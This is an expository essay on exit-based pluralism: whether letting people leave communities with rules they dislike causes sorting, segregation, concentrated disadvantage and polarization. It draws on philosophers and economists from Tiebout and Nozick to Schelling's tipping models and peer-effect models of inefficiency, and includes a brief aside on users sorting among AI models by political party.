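# Sorting, Segregation and Fragmentation as Costs of Exit-Based Pluralism

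## What exit-based pluralism is and what it is said to cost

Exit-based pluralism is a way of handling disagreement by letting people choose among communities with different rules. A person who dislikes the rules of a town, a school or a club can leave for another one, so people don't all have to agree on a single set of rules. Economists have studied the idea since the 1950s, mainly with local governments in mind, and the philosophers Robert Nozick and Chandran Kukathas have defended versions of it on grounds of liberty. Critics reply that leaving does harm, much of it to people other than those who leave. They argue that exit sorts people into like-minded communities, strands the poor in places that are losing money and jobs, and drives political camps further apart.

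### Common rules and the trouble with unanimity

People who live together need some rules that bind everyone, including those who would have chosen differently. Majority voting produces such rules, but the same people can lose every time. The philosopher Ryan Muldoon points out in *Local Diversity and Polycentric Democracy* that under winner-take-all voting, a group with 30 percent of the votes may never get its way, rather than getting it 30 percent of the time.

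In their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock examined the obvious remedy of requiring everyone's agreement. They argue in the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* that any weaker rule lets the winners harm the losers without compensating them. If everyone must agree, anyone who stands to lose can refuse until the others pay compensation, so the harm a person can expect from collective decisions drops to zero. They give the example of a factory whose smoke fouls nearby houses. If the damage is real, both sides should agree to some scheme that taxes the homeowners and subsidizes a filter for the factory.

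Groups give up unanimity anyway because it encourages people to hold out. When everyone must sign, the most stubborn member can demand the whole gain in return for signing. Buchanan and Tullock illustrate this in *The Costs of Decision-Making* with towns where any 20 percent of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. A builder there needs the consent of 80 percent, which is far easier to get than 100 percent because an owner who turns down an offer may not find enough allies to block the project.

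Their general argument weighs two costs. Let K be the number of people, out of N, whose agreement a rule requires. The expected harm from adverse decisions, C(K), falls as K rises and reaches zero when K equals N. The cost of bargaining, D(K), rises with K and climbs steeply near N. A rational person prefers the rule with the lowest total, C(K) + D(K), and when bargaining costs are high, that rule requires less than unanimity. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, the political scientist Douglas Rae (1975) goes further and argues that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible. One difficulty is that a veto protects whatever rule is already in force, so people who never agreed to that rule must go on living under it.

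### Leaving as a substitute for consent

Suppose the town of Highfield has high taxes and strong schools, while neighboring Lowfield has low taxes and ordinary schools. If one government ran both, residents would have to fight over a single tax rate, and many would resent the result. With two governments, a couple with small children can move to Highfield and a retired couple can move to Lowfield, so each household lives under rules it picked without having to persuade anyone else.

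Exit of this kind reduces both costs that Buchanan and Tullock describe. If a town council's decision would cost a household $20,000 and moving costs $5,000, the household can limit its loss to $5,000 by leaving. It also has little reason to spend years arguing with its neighbors. Buchanan (1996), in *Federalism and Individual Sovereignty*, adds that people who would never move benefit too, because local politicians who fear losing a few mobile residents must treat everyone with restraint. The legal scholar Ilya Somin (2014), in *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom*, stresses that a decision to move usually takes effect, while a single ballot almost never changes an election result.

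States have made the same trade in the European Union, which, unlike most federations, has an exit clause, Article 50 of its treaty. In *Heterogeneity, Vetoes, and Exit Clauses in Federal Systems*, Huysmans (2018) explains the clause by arguing that countries joining a diverse union may insist on a right to leave, especially when they will have no veto over later policy changes.

In a Liberty Fund (2013) exchange on Buchanan's work, the economist Viktor Vanberg argued that a member's "veto" in an exit-based system amounts to a right to go elsewhere. Its effectiveness, he said, depends on whether the member can reach an acceptable alternative.

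### Tiebout's towns and Hirschman's two responses

The economist Charles Tiebout gave the idea of competing towns its standard form in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave had argued that no market could settle how much governments should spend on shared goods, because people understate what they want in the hope that others will pay. Tiebout answered that local spending can avoid this problem because households reveal what they want when they choose a town. His model assumes that people move freely, know what each town taxes and provides, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so they don't need a local job. It also assumes no spillovers, meaning that one town's services neither help nor harm another town. Each package of services has a population at which it costs least per head, and towns attract or discourage newcomers until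 they reach it. Under these conditions, people end up close to the mix of taxes and services they prefer, and they get closer as towns become more numerous and varied. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States*, a chapter from a 2006 Lincoln Institute of Land Policy conference, compares this result to the first welfare theorem, which proves that an ideal competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off.

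In the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two main ways members can respond to a failing organization. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within by voting, arguing or protesting, which he called voice. Hirschman worried that easy exit weakens voice. When the parents who complain most about a public school move their children to a private one, the school loses the people most likely to have improved it, and its officials may welcome hearing fewer complaints. Buchanan sees less conflict between the two. Dividing a country into small units gives people more options for exit, and it also strengthens voice, because one vote is more likely to be decisive among 100 voters than among a million.

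### The three alleged costs

The first objection to exit is that it produces homogeneous communities. Defenders largely agree, and many of them count this as a benefit. *The Costs of Decision-Making* predicts that people who resemble each other will bargain more easily, and Buchanan expects a person to feel less threatened among similar peers, whether groups divide along racial, ethnic, religious or economic lines. Critics worry that a taste for certain services is hard to distinguish from a taste for certain neighbors. Tiebout conceded in a footnote that people also want to live near "nice" people, and that a larger number of towns helps them do so. He also expected zoning laws and "implicit agreements among realtors" to hold a town at its ideal size. White suburbs in the America of 1956 used both to keep Black families out.

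The charge of concentrated disadvantage concerns the people who stay in neighborhoods where poverty, joblessness and weak institutions occur together. If the richest households leave first, a town must spread the fixed costs of its schools and police over a smaller tax base. Those who remain pay more and get less, and, as Muldoon argues, they have no vote in the places whose gains helped to cause their losses. Tiebout's model rules out this outcome by assuming that there are no spillovers and that everyone can move.

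Critics also blame exit for polarization. People in a like-minded community meet fewer opponents and hear fewer opposing arguments, so their opinions may harden and their dislike of outsiders may grow. But exit could also reduce hostility, because groups that no longer have to fight over a single rule have less reason to resent each other. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

### Four words that describe different things

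Writers on this subject often use "sorting", "segregation", "fragmentation" and "polarization" interchangeably, which causes much confusion. Sorting happens when similar people end up together through their own choices. For example, parents who care about schools might all buy houses in Highfield.

Segregation is the uneven spread of groups across places, schools or information sources, whatever the cause. A suburb whose property deeds once forbade sales to Black buyers was segregated, even though the families it shut out had not chosen to live apart.

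Fragmentation has two senses. Municipal fragmentation is the division of one urban area among many separate local governments. By Muldoon's count, American counties contain from one to 150 local governments, with a median of about ten. A county with 150 is highly fragmented even if all its towns have the same mix of residents. Epistemic fragmentation is the loss of facts and sources that different groups share. Two neighbors are fragmented in this sense if they follow different news outlets and cannot agree on whether crime rose last year.

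Polarization means that groups grow further apart in their opinions (issue polarization) or come to dislike each other more (affective polarization). The voters of two national parties can come to loathe each other without any of them moving house.

### The chain from leaving to harm

The case against exit depends on four claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. People can leave. Other communities exist and will take them, and they can afford the move.
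2. People do leave, and they do it because of the rules or services on offer.
3. The leaving separates groups that would otherwise have lived, learned or argued together.
4. The separation does harm, to the people who left, to those who stayed, or to the wider society.

If a link in the chain fails, segregation can still do harm, but something other than exit is to blame. The early links are weaker than Tiebout's model supposes. Muldoon, drawing on US Census Bureau data for 2010–11, reports that only about a fifth of the Americans who want to move do so, most of them young renters. About 20 percent of the population moved each year in the 1960s and about 10 percent do now, with some 3.5 percent leaving their county. The most common reason for moving is to get a nicer house, and the least common is dissatisfaction with public services. Moving for a nicer house can still separate rich from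 poor, because expensive houses tend to be near each other, but then housing prices cause much of the separation that critics attribute to a choice among rules.

The same figures are also a problem for defenders of exit. Exit would separate no one if nobody could leave, and no one would be stuck if everybody could. The charge that exit concentrates disadvantage therefore applies most strongly where only some people can leave, and the census figures show a country in that position.

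### The selection problem

Even where groups have plainly separated, it is hard to learn what the separation did to them. Suppose children in Highfield average 70 on a test and children in Lowfield average 60. The schools may explain the gap. But Highfield's parents chose the town for its schools, and children with such parents might have scored well anywhere. The visible gap is a sum:

observed gap = effect of Highfield on the children who live there + gap these two sets of children would have shown if all had grown up in Lowfield

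A comparison of averages shows only the total of these terms. If the second term is 8 points, the town itself adds only 2. This is the selection problem, the difficulty of distinguishing the effect a place or source has on people from differences in who chooses it. It recurs throughout the subject. A town that votes heavily for one party may have changed its newcomers' views or attracted people who already supported that party, and readers of a partisan website may have held their opinions before they found it. Comparing movers with stayers does not solve the problem, because in the United States that largely means comparing young renters with older homeowners.

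Different methods address different links. Theory can show that an outcome follows from stated assumptions, as when Thomas Schelling showed that mild preferences about neighbors can produce strong separation, but it cannot show that the assumptions hold in a given city. Surveys can record how many people want to leave, how many do and what reasons they give, which provides direct evidence on the first two links. Surveys that compare communities to measure harm, however, face the selection problem.

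Randomized trials deal with it best. If a lottery decides which families receive help to move, the winners and losers are alike on average at the start, so later differences between them come from the offer. But a trial that moves a few hundred families provides little evidence about what would happen to a city if everyone moved. Natural experiments can cover whole cities. Instead of a lottery, they rely on an event outside people's control, such as a court order or the demolition of a housing block. They are convincing only if the event had nothing to do with the kind of people it affected.

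Simulations can combine several steps of a process and run them forward in time. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) could use experiments to show which AI models people of each party choose, and how a model changes when it learns from one party's preferences. They needed a simulation to show what happens when choosing and learning feed each other over many rounds, which no single experiment could do. The simulation shows where that loop leads under the conditions they built in, but not whether the loop is under way in the market.

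The question arises for AI because people can now choose among models with different values and customize the one they choose. *Positive Alignment*, a 2026 paper, favors this variety, arguing that reasonable communities disagree about what is good. Törnberg and colleagues draw on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose xAI's Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one possible end point, in which communities of belief break up into isolated pairs of one person and one AI, each pair with its own standards of evidence.

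## Philosophical arguments about who bears the cost of leaving

The philosophical case for exit rests on freedom, and most of the objections to it concern the people left behind.

### The case for exit

Robert Nozick set out the best-known version in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he asked what utopia could mean for people who disagree about how to live. His answer begins with a thought experiment, which Bader reconstructs in *The framework for utopia*. Each person can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them. The inhabitants can do the same, so anyone who dislikes a world can imagine a better one and move there. A world is stable if none of its members can imagine another stable world they would rather live in. Everyone in a stable world therefore thinks it is the best one possible, and because people's standards differ, there will be many stable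 worlds.

In real life, communities take the place of worlds. Nozick's "framework for utopia" lets people found, join and leave communities, but nobody may impose one on everyone. He identifies this framework with the minimal state, which only protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. He had already defended that state using a theory of individual rights. Kukathas (2012) notes in *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia* that Nozick presents the argument from utopia as an independent defence of the minimal state, so a reader who rejects the theory of rights still has to answer it.

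Kukathas's own version, in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), requires even less agreement. He pictures a free society as a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration. Each island is an association with its own rules, and the islands need not share a conception of justice. The basic liberty is freedom of association, which includes the freedom to leave. Outsiders should tolerate even a harsh association if its members may leave. Kukathas accepts that members may lose a great deal by leaving, but he holds that they can still be free to do so.

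Moving costs are a more serious problem for Nozick's argument. Suppose a household rates its own town at 60 and a neighboring town at 80, and moving would cost it the equivalent of 30. It will stay, even though it prefers the other town. Bader concludes that a stable community counts as a utopia only if its members can leave without cost and nobody has forced them to stay. Whether real communities meet these conditions is an empirical question. Kukathas avoids that question, but as a result his free society could contain many people who detest the rules they live under and stay because leaving would cost them too much.

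Somin's case rests on the claim that an individual's choice to move is decisive, while an individual's vote almost never is. He puts the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election at about 1 in 60 million, and says nobody would call a person religiously free if they had only that chance of choosing their religion. Because people who move decide where they will live, they have a reason to learn about their options that voters lack. In a 2009 survey, only 24 percent of Americans knew that the "cap and trade" bill then before Congress dealt with the environment. Yet between 1880 and 1920, about a million Black southerners, most with very little schooling, learned enough about conditions in the North and West to move there, although southern governments often tried to keep them ignorant.

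That migration is Somin's best evidence, because those who left could not have won better treatment by voting in the South. But people who move only choose which rules to live under, while a vote can change the rules themselves. A move can also change the taxes and schools of neighbors who stay, and they have no say in it.

### What leaving does to those outside

Muldoon objects that the rich outbid the poor for the things that help people get ahead. He likes the idea of letting people with different values live by different rules, and he does not assume that the rich owe the poor a subsidy.

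The first step is to separate willingness to pay from ability to pay. Suppose Highfield has $1 million of taxable property per pupil and Lowfield has $300,000. A 1 percent tax raises $10,000 per pupil in Highfield and $3,000 in Lowfield. If Lowfield's parents care more about schools and vote for a 2 percent tax, they still raise $6,000 per pupil, and they would need a rate of about 3.3 percent to match Highfield. Both towns hire from the same pool of teachers, which neither can enlarge, so the better teachers tend to go to Highfield. Muldoon grants that if rich towns trained their own additional teachers, it would be hard to call their spending wrong. The objection therefore depends on how far one town's gain is another's loss.

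Sorting then reinforces itself. Better teachers raise their pupils' later earnings, and businesses open where customers have money. Lowfield's higher tax rate deters the newcomers who might have widened its tax base. Once the population falls below some threshold, shops close and the town can no longer pay for basic services. People with money and flexibility leave early. Those who liked the town best may lose it and, as house prices and the local job market decline, also lose the means to move.

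Lowfield's residents also lose their voice. Members of a permanent minority can at least argue with the majority and appeal to what they share as fellow citizens, but Lowfield's residents have no such standing in Highfield, where any help they get will count as generosity rather than something owed. Muldoon thinks this may be worse than losing every vote.

People can withdraw in a similar way without moving house. Muldoon's example is the homeowners' association, a private body that sets rules and provides services for a neighborhood. Its members may build their own pool, then vote against a public one and seek exemption from the taxes that would pay for it. In the textbook story, Alice and Bob form a golf club because Carol doesn't want a course. In Muldoon's version, Carol wants one too, but Alice and Bob would rather play without her.

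In the census figures Muldoon cites, only one in five Americans who want to move do so, which fits his picture of people left stuck. But public services are the least common reason for moving, so competition between towns over rules can't explain much of Lowfield's decline. Muldoon himself attributes the emptying of the Rust Belt mainly to automation, trade and the loss of industry.

Somin replies that taxes and regulation affect where the jobs are, so a move for work may also be a move for policy, and that surveys seldom cover this. He is right that such moves shouldn't be dismissed, but his point doesn't show how many of them policy caused. He also reports that households with incomes under $5,000 a year are twice as likely as the general population to move between states, because they own little that they can't take with them. This is compatible with Muldoon's figure, since Somin is counting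 moves and Muldoon is counting people who got the move they wanted. A poor family may move often and never reach the town it would have picked. Neither figure shows whether better-off residents leave declining towns first or how much their leaving harms those who stay, and the downward-spiral argument depends on both.

### Whether separation is itself unjust

Muldoon objects mainly to what separation does to outsiders. In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes the broader claim that racial justice in the United States requires integration, by which she means people of different races taking part in the same institutions as equals. She had set out the core of this argument in *Racial Integration as a Compelling Interest* (2004), where she writes that segregation cuts Black Americans off from the informal networks through which people find jobs and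 holds down the value of their homes, which makes it harder for them to borrow and start a business. She cites a calculation that tax rates are 65 percent higher in Black and multiethnic suburbs than in white suburbs, after allowing for differences in affluence.

Anderson traces this segregation to past wrongdoing but says it would be unjust whatever its origin, because race should play no part in shutting people out of opportunities. Her democratic argument is that officials who grow up apart from some of the people they govern will not know those people's circumstances and will tend to neglect them. The institutions where citizens discuss public matters, such as schools, workplaces and neighborhoods, must therefore be mixed. She does not extend this requirement to private life, because a law against avoiding people of another race in one's intimate relations would violate freedom of association.

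If Anderson is right, separation can be unjust even if everyone chose their community freely. But her first argument against segregation is based on its effects on people's chances, so it would not apply where a separate community gave its members equally good schools, credit and contacts.

In *Equality, Citizenship, and Segregation* (2013), the education scholar Michael Merry argues that the link between segregation and disadvantage is contingent, as the political theorist Andrew Valls puts it in the foreword. Merry accepts most of the harms Anderson lists but attributes them to conditions that often accompany segregation, such as poverty and bad housing. He writes that integration is "not a proxy for justice". He defends what he calls voluntary separation, in which a stigmatized group that already lives apart takes control of the terms of its separation, for instance by running its own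 schools. His cases include Hindu and Muslim schools in the Netherlands. Dutch Catholics once had their own schools, sports clubs and newspapers, and many people there still see separation as a means of emancipation.

Merry's 2013 *Book review* of *The Imperative of Integration* questions some of Anderson's evidence. Anderson observes that the gap between Black and white test scores is widest in the states with the most segregated schools. Merry answers that those states' school systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that segregation causes the gap. This is the selection problem again, and it also weakens Merry's position, because a successful separate school may owe its results to the families who chose it. In response to the argument from democracy, Merry doubts that officials from a minority group will be any more responsive to its poorest members than other officials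 are.

Merry's argument gives defenders of exit only limited support. It applies to stigmatized groups responding to a separation they did not create, and only where separation improves equality and citizenship for the wider society as well as for the group. A rich suburb that wanted to keep its tax base to itself would meet neither condition.

### Who should have to move

Even if integration did everything Anderson hopes, someone would have to move, and in practice it is usually poor Black families who move to white neighborhoods. Shelby (2016), in *Dark Ghettos*, argues that they have no duty to do so. Poama (2017), in *Staying in or moving out?*, takes Shelby's main point to be that the people who have gained most from an unjust system should bear most of the burden of correcting it. Under integration, the victims are expected to leave their homes and risk hostility from new neighbors,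 while almost nothing is expected of the affluent. If the state helps only those who go, families face a "choice under duress". Shelby would end housing discrimination and spend heavily on jobs and homes in poor Black neighborhoods, so that residents could leave or stay.

Shelby also doubts that integration reduces inequality much, but his argument about fairness doesn't depend on this, because even a program that worked could put the burden on the wrong people. Poama therefore focuses on feasibility. He thinks that governments have little money for this purpose and that integration has the better record. A package generous enough to rebuild neighborhoods and also help people leave would require a society more willing to redistribute than the United States is now. If Poama is right about the budget, Shelby's principle still holds, but following it may mean that fewer families leave.

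Residents' own preferences also matter here. Sundstrom (2013) interviewed housing professionals and activists in Oakland and San Francisco, and reports in *Commentary on Elizabeth Anderson's The Imperative of Integration* that integration sometimes came up but was not a prominent demand. Affected communities more often ask for safe, affordable housing and for development they control.

### Unjust patterns that nobody intended

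Anderson and Shelby both write about segregation caused by racism. Soon (2021), in *The Problem of Sorting*, considers the effects of innocent choices that keep people apart. People befriend, marry and live near others like themselves. No single choice of this kind wrongs anyone, and liberals think people should be free to make such choices. But together these choices can keep job leads, useful introductions and good schools within groups that already have more than their share.

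Soon lists several ways this can come about without prejudice. House hunters hear about neighborhoods from friends and relatives, so people with separate social circles search separate parts of a city. Homeowners limit how densely others may build to protect their schools and home values, which raises prices and keeps poorer families out. They have the same reason to vote for these limits whether or not they are racially hostile. Disadvantaged groups also sort themselves. Some Black students prefer historically Black colleges for cultural reasons and may miss out on the contacts that elite, mostly white universities provide.

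The injustice here comes from sorting combined with an existing inequality between the groups that sort. Soon reports median wealth of $171,000 for white American households and $17,150 for Black ones. If the two groups were equally wealthy and well connected, the same friendships and marriages would pass on roughly equal advantages. A government could therefore reduce either the sorting or the inequality, and reducing the inequality would interfere less with people's choice of friends.

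Soon herself focuses on sorting. She doesn't think people should pick their friends for the sake of justice, because one person's choices make no visible difference to the pattern. She argues that nobody has a claim to another person's friendship, but that it is wrong to discriminate in offering others the chance to become friends. In her view, the state should arrange the places where people meet, such as neighborhoods and online networks, so that they meet a varied set of others, and then leave people alone, though she doubts this would be enough.

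### Paying for exit and the right to exclude

Defenders of exit can propose making it easier to leave. Muldoon proposes cash for people who can't afford to move, or a service that matches them with towns and employers. This would answer Bader's worry about moving costs and help some people leave failing towns. But it would also empty those towns faster, so it is a poor remedy for anyone who wants to stay.

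Redistribution between communities addresses the first step of Muldoon's argument instead. If the state gave Lowfield $7,000 per pupil, both towns could spend $10,000 at a tax rate of 1 percent, and any remaining difference would reflect what their residents wanted. Exit would then work more as its defenders describe. But Nozick could not accept this remedy, since his minimal state may not tax Highfield to support Lowfield. Muldoon's reservation is more practical. He thinks state money can keep a shrinking town's basic services going without changing the reasons people and businesses leave.

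Neither kind of help is much use to a family that no town will admit. Graham (2021), in *The right to move and the right to exclude*, criticizes Somin from the opposite direction to Muldoon, for giving communities too little power to keep people out. Graham argues that some shared goods require limits on entry. Speakers of a minority language may have to restrict house sales to fellow speakers for the language to survive, and a village that wants to stay rural must stop landowners from selling to builders. Refusing entry is a loss of freedom for the newcomer, Graham says, "but then so is forced association." He concedes that departures can also leave those who remain less free, because a continuing loss of people and money may make it harder to change a country's regime.

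Graham argues that communities may turn people away because those people would have meaningful alternatives in the more varied world he recommends. His defense of exclusion therefore depends on those alternatives existing. They do when several towns offer decent schools at different prices, but if every well-funded town in a region forbids cheap housing, each may claim the same right to exclude, and a poor family still has nowhere to go. For private clubs, Muldoon suggests offering favorable tax treatment in return for guaranteed membership, which clubs that prefer to choose their members would forgo.

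## Formal models of how individual moves separate communities

Soon argues that innocent choices can add up to an unjust pattern. Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) shows how such choices add up, using a method anyone can repeat with pennies, nickels and a sheet of paper. Economists later added schools, taxes and house prices so they could ask whether a pattern in which nobody has a reason to move is also a good one.

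### Mild preferences on a checkerboard

Schelling placed 138 counters of two colors at random on a board of 208 squares. Each counter stands for a person, whose neighbors are the occupants of the eight surrounding squares. People are content if at least half of their neighbors share their color. Anyone discontented moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition, and the moves continue until everyone is content.

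Everyone in Schelling's model would have been content with an even split between the two colors. At the start of one run, about half of the average person's neighbors were the same color as that person, and 43 people were discontented. By the end, the average share had risen to about four-fifths, and the number of people with no neighbors of the other color had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling moved the same people in a different order, they ended up even more segregated.

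People end up more separated than they demanded because each move affects others. Someone who leaves a block makes it less attractive to neighbors of the same color, and their arrival elsewhere may put a neighbor of the other color in the minority. People who were content then move too. How much people separate depends heavily on how many like neighbors they want. Like neighbors outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1 when people wanted about a third of their neighbors to be like themselves, and by four to one or more when they wanted half.

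A community can become homogeneous because its members seek each other's company, even if none of them wants to avoid anyone. In another version of the model, people wanted three neighbors of their own color and did not care who occupied the other five squares, yet more than 75 percent of their neighbors ended up being their own color.

### A neighborhood that tips

Schelling's other model replaces the board with a single neighborhood that has a fixed boundary. Everyone inside cares about the neighborhood's overall mix. The same reasoning applies to a club, a school or a workplace. Suppose 100 white and 50 Black people would all like to live there, but each will leave if the other group becomes too large relative to their own. The most tolerant white person accepts two Black residents per white resident, the median accepts one, and the least tolerant accepts none, with the rest spread evenly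 between them. Black people's limits follow the same pattern.

The least tolerant always leave first, so the whites inside at any time are the most tolerant ones. If there are W of them, they will all stay as long as the number of Black residents is no more than

W × (2 − W/50).

If there are B Black residents, they will all stay as long as the number of whites is no more than

B × (2 − B/25).

If a neighborhood starts with 25 Black and 25 white residents, everyone inside is content, since 25 Black residents accept up to 25 whites and 25 whites accept up to 37 Black residents. But because whites would accept more Black residents than live there, whites outside are willing to move in. When the 26th white resident arrives, the least tolerant Black resident leaves, which worsens the ratio for the other 24. No smaller group of Black residents would accept 26 whites either, so they keep leaving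 until none remain, while more whites move in until there are 100. If the neighborhood had started with 10 whites and 30 Black residents, the whites would have left instead.

A mixture can last only if both groups are exactly at their limits, because otherwise someone would enter or leave. The two formulas meet at only one such point, about 22 whites and 34 Black residents. If one more white person arrives, the 23 whites will accept 35 Black residents, so more whites enter, while the 34 Black residents will accept fewer than 22 whites and begin to leave. If a white person leaves instead, the reverse happens. The only stable outcomes are an all-white neighborhood and an all-Black one.

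A neighborhood "tips" when the arrival of one group leads members of the other to leave, and each departure encourages more. Tipping can begin at a mix far from the one the typical resident would accept. Here the median member of each group would accept equal numbers, yet a neighborhood with equal numbers does not stay mixed. Schelling made the same point about the common estimate that most white Americans would tolerate a neighborhood that was 20 percent Black, arguing that any tipping would tend to happen at some other figure. Researchers have since looked for the tipping point in census data.

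Greater tolerance can make a mixed neighborhood stable. If there are 100 people in each group and the most tolerant accept a ratio of five to one, a mix of 80 and 80 is stable. The neighborhood will reach that mix from any starting point with slightly more than 40 percent of each group present. But an all-white neighborhood is also stable under the same preferences, because no Black family wants to be the first to arrive, and more than 25 would have to arrive at the same time to start a shift toward a mix. The outcome therefore depends on the neighborhood's history as well as its residents' preferences.

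Limits on entry, which Graham defends as a way to preserve a community's distinct character, can also preserve a racial mix. When there are twice as many whites as Black people, and tolerance limits are as generous as five to one, whites eventually overwhelm the neighborhood by numbers alone. The mix holds if no more than 40 whites may live there.

### Residents who want a mix

Schelling first interpreted his limits as describing people who would rather live among their own group. He then noticed that the same formulas fit people who prefer mixed neighborhoods but will leave if they are too badly outnumbered. Both interpretations give the same results, because the outcome depends only on the point at which each person leaves.

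On his checkerboard, Schelling also tried people who wanted some neighbors of each color. Mixed patterns appeared, but they took many more moves, and the search for mixed surroundings left patches of empty squares. In later models, people liked an even mix best but preferred being in the majority to being in the minority, and segregation still emerged and persisted. A few chance moves can set off a wave of departures from a mixed area because many residents are close to their limit, while a single newcomer to an area with only one group pushes nobody past their limit.

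These results weaken a central claim of Tiebout's theory, that people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. Schelling observed that in almost any American metropolitan area it was easy to find neighborhoods that were nearly all white or nearly all Black, and hard to find one that would stay mixed until a buyer had paid off the house. A family that would have liked a mixed neighborhood had to choose one of the extremes, so we can infer little about its preferences from its choice.

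### Why a stable pattern can be wasteful

In Schelling's models, neighbors affect only each other's contentment. Neighbors can also affect how well children learn, through classmates, role models and job contacts. Economists call these influences peer effects. *Equilibrium and Inefficiency in a Community Model with Peer Group Effects* (De Bartolome, 1990) and *Education, Income Distribution, and Growth* (Bénabou, 1994) both show that when there are peer effects, people's moves can lead to an inefficient outcome.

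Suppose Highfield and Lowfield have 100 households each, and half of all households are advantaged. Let s be the share of a town's households that are advantaged, and let g(s) measure how good the town is for children. The value of g(s) is 0 in a town with no advantaged households, 0.8 in an evenly mixed town, and 1 in a town where all households are advantaged. An advantaged household gains 10 × g(s) from its town, and any other household gains 8 × g(s).

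If both towns are evenly mixed, each advantaged household gets 8 and each of the others gets 6.4, for a total of 1,440. If the advantaged all live in Highfield, they get 10 each and everyone in Lowfield gets nothing, for a total of 1,000. Highfield as a whole gains 280 from the separation and Lowfield loses 720.

The mixture is still unstable. Suppose that, by chance, Highfield ends up with 51 advantaged households and Lowfield with 49. Highfield is now slightly better, and for each unit of difference in g, an advantaged household will pay 10 to live there, while any other household will pay 8. Advantaged households therefore outbid the others for the next available house in Highfield. This widens the difference between the towns, and the process repeats until the two groups are completely separated. If a home in Highfield then costs 9 more than one in Lowfield, nobody wants to move. An advantaged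 household would lose 10 by leaving and save only 9, while a household in Lowfield would pay 9 for something worth 8 to it.

If the landlords live elsewhere, even the advantaged end up worse off. They get 10 from Highfield but pay 9 in extra rent, which leaves them with 1, compared with 8 when the towns were mixed. No single household can prevent this by staying put, and each does better by moving, given the two towns as they are.

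High prices in Highfield do not correct the problem. De Bartolome describes the difference in land prices as a transfer payment, not the price of a better peer group. An advantaged household that leaves Lowfield pays a landlord in Highfield but pays nothing for the harm to the neighbors it leaves behind. In de Bartolome's inefficient outcome, however, the communities remain mixed, so peer effects can cause waste without complete separation. This outcome arises when peer effects are neither too strong nor too weak.

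Bénabou shows why the incentive to separate is a poor guide to whether separation is worthwhile. Households sort according to who gains more from a better town, however small the difference, so the towns would separate just as completely if the figures were 10 and 9.99. Whether separation is efficient also depends on how much good an advantaged household does in each place. In the example, raising the advantaged share from zero to half adds 0.8 to g, while raising it from half to all adds only 0.2, so these households do far more good when they are spread out. If g(0.5) were 0.5 instead, mixing would yield only 900, and separation would be better. The two are equal when g(0.5) is about 0.56. The case against sorting therefore depends on the shape of g, which theory alone can't determine.

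The advantaged may also outbid others for homes in a good town because they are richer or can borrow more cheaply, even if their children would gain no more from living there. Bénabou uses this to explain how segregation can persist after the laws that imposed it end. While Black families are barred from bidding for suburban homes, white families buy them cheaply. When the ban ends, prices rise to reflect the quality of the suburb, so white owners keep the gain and Black families must pay the full price. The resulting wealth gap may be enough to keep the groups apart. In a later census, this separation would look like free choice among affordable homes, although exclusion had created much of the difference in what households could afford.

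Bénabou's earlier *Workings of a city* (1993) models an economy in which workers learn skills partly from those around them. As it becomes easier for highly skilled workers to live apart from everyone else, more people end up without work, and whole neighborhoods may drop out of the labor force. If the skilled can separate completely, the productive part of the economy collapses and they lose their own gains. This extreme result follows from strong assumptions, including that the city needs both kinds of worker.

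### When sorting by taste is efficient

Sorting has very different effects if people differ in what they want and don't affect each other. Suppose a park costs 20 per household, and half the households in the two towns value it at 30 and half at 5. If the towns are mixed, there is a net loss of 500 when both build a park and no gain or loss when neither does. If the 100 households that value a park at 30 gather in Highfield and build one there, they gain 10 each, or 1,000 in all, and nobody in Lowfield loses anything, which is the benefit Tiebout had in mind.

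The result needs Tiebout's assumptions about free movement, many towns and no spillovers. Households must also care about what a town provides, not who else lives there, and each newcomer must pay the cost their arrival imposes on the town. *The Theory of Local Public Goods Twenty-Five Years After Tiebout* (1982) calls the assumptions needed for efficiency fairly restrictive. When they fail, there may be the wrong number of towns, with the wrong residents and services.

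The last condition fails in most American suburbs, because they tax property. Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2012), in *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization*, tried to measure the resulting loss of efficiency. They modeled a metropolitan area with several towns, households of different incomes and a housing supply that responds to prices, and calibrated the model to match a realistic economy. They compared the most efficient arrangement with two others funded by property taxes, one with many local governments and one with a single government for the whole area. Decentralization with property taxes lost most or all of the gains possible from efficient decentralization, and the single government often did better.

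The loss comes from households that move to a well-funded town and buy a small house. Suppose Highfield spends $10,000 per household and pays for it with a 2 percent property tax. A family in a $200,000 house pays $4,000, and its neighbors must cover the other $6,000. The family has no reason to consider that cost when it decides to move. A head tax, which charges every household in a town the same amount, would remove the problem. Calabrese and colleagues show that decentralization with head taxes can be efficient, but a head tax takes the largest share of income from the poor.

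This finding supports critics of exit less than it first appears to. It counts against dividing a metropolitan area among many governments that tax property, but the waste comes from poorer households moving into rich towns, whereas critics worry about rich households leaving poor ones. It also implies that Highfield's residents have a financial reason to forbid small houses, which Soon describes as one way homeowners keep poorer families out.

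Epple and Romano (2015), in *Equilibrium and efficient provision of local public goods with peer effects*, add the influence of neighbors to such a model. Efficiency would then require a tax that depends on both the type of household and the town it chooses. In the earlier example, suppose advantaged households had to pay a surcharge of 3 for each unit by which Highfield was better than Lowfield. Their highest bid would fall from 10 to 7, below the 8 that others would pay, and the towns would move back toward an even mix. To impose such a tax, a real government would have to charge families according to how good they are as neighbors, which few voters would accept.

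In *Fiscal Decentralization with Distortionary Taxation*, Brueckner (2004) compared the benefit of matching services to tastes with the harm done when governments compete for mobile taxpayers, and found in simulations that either could be larger.

### Who leaves first

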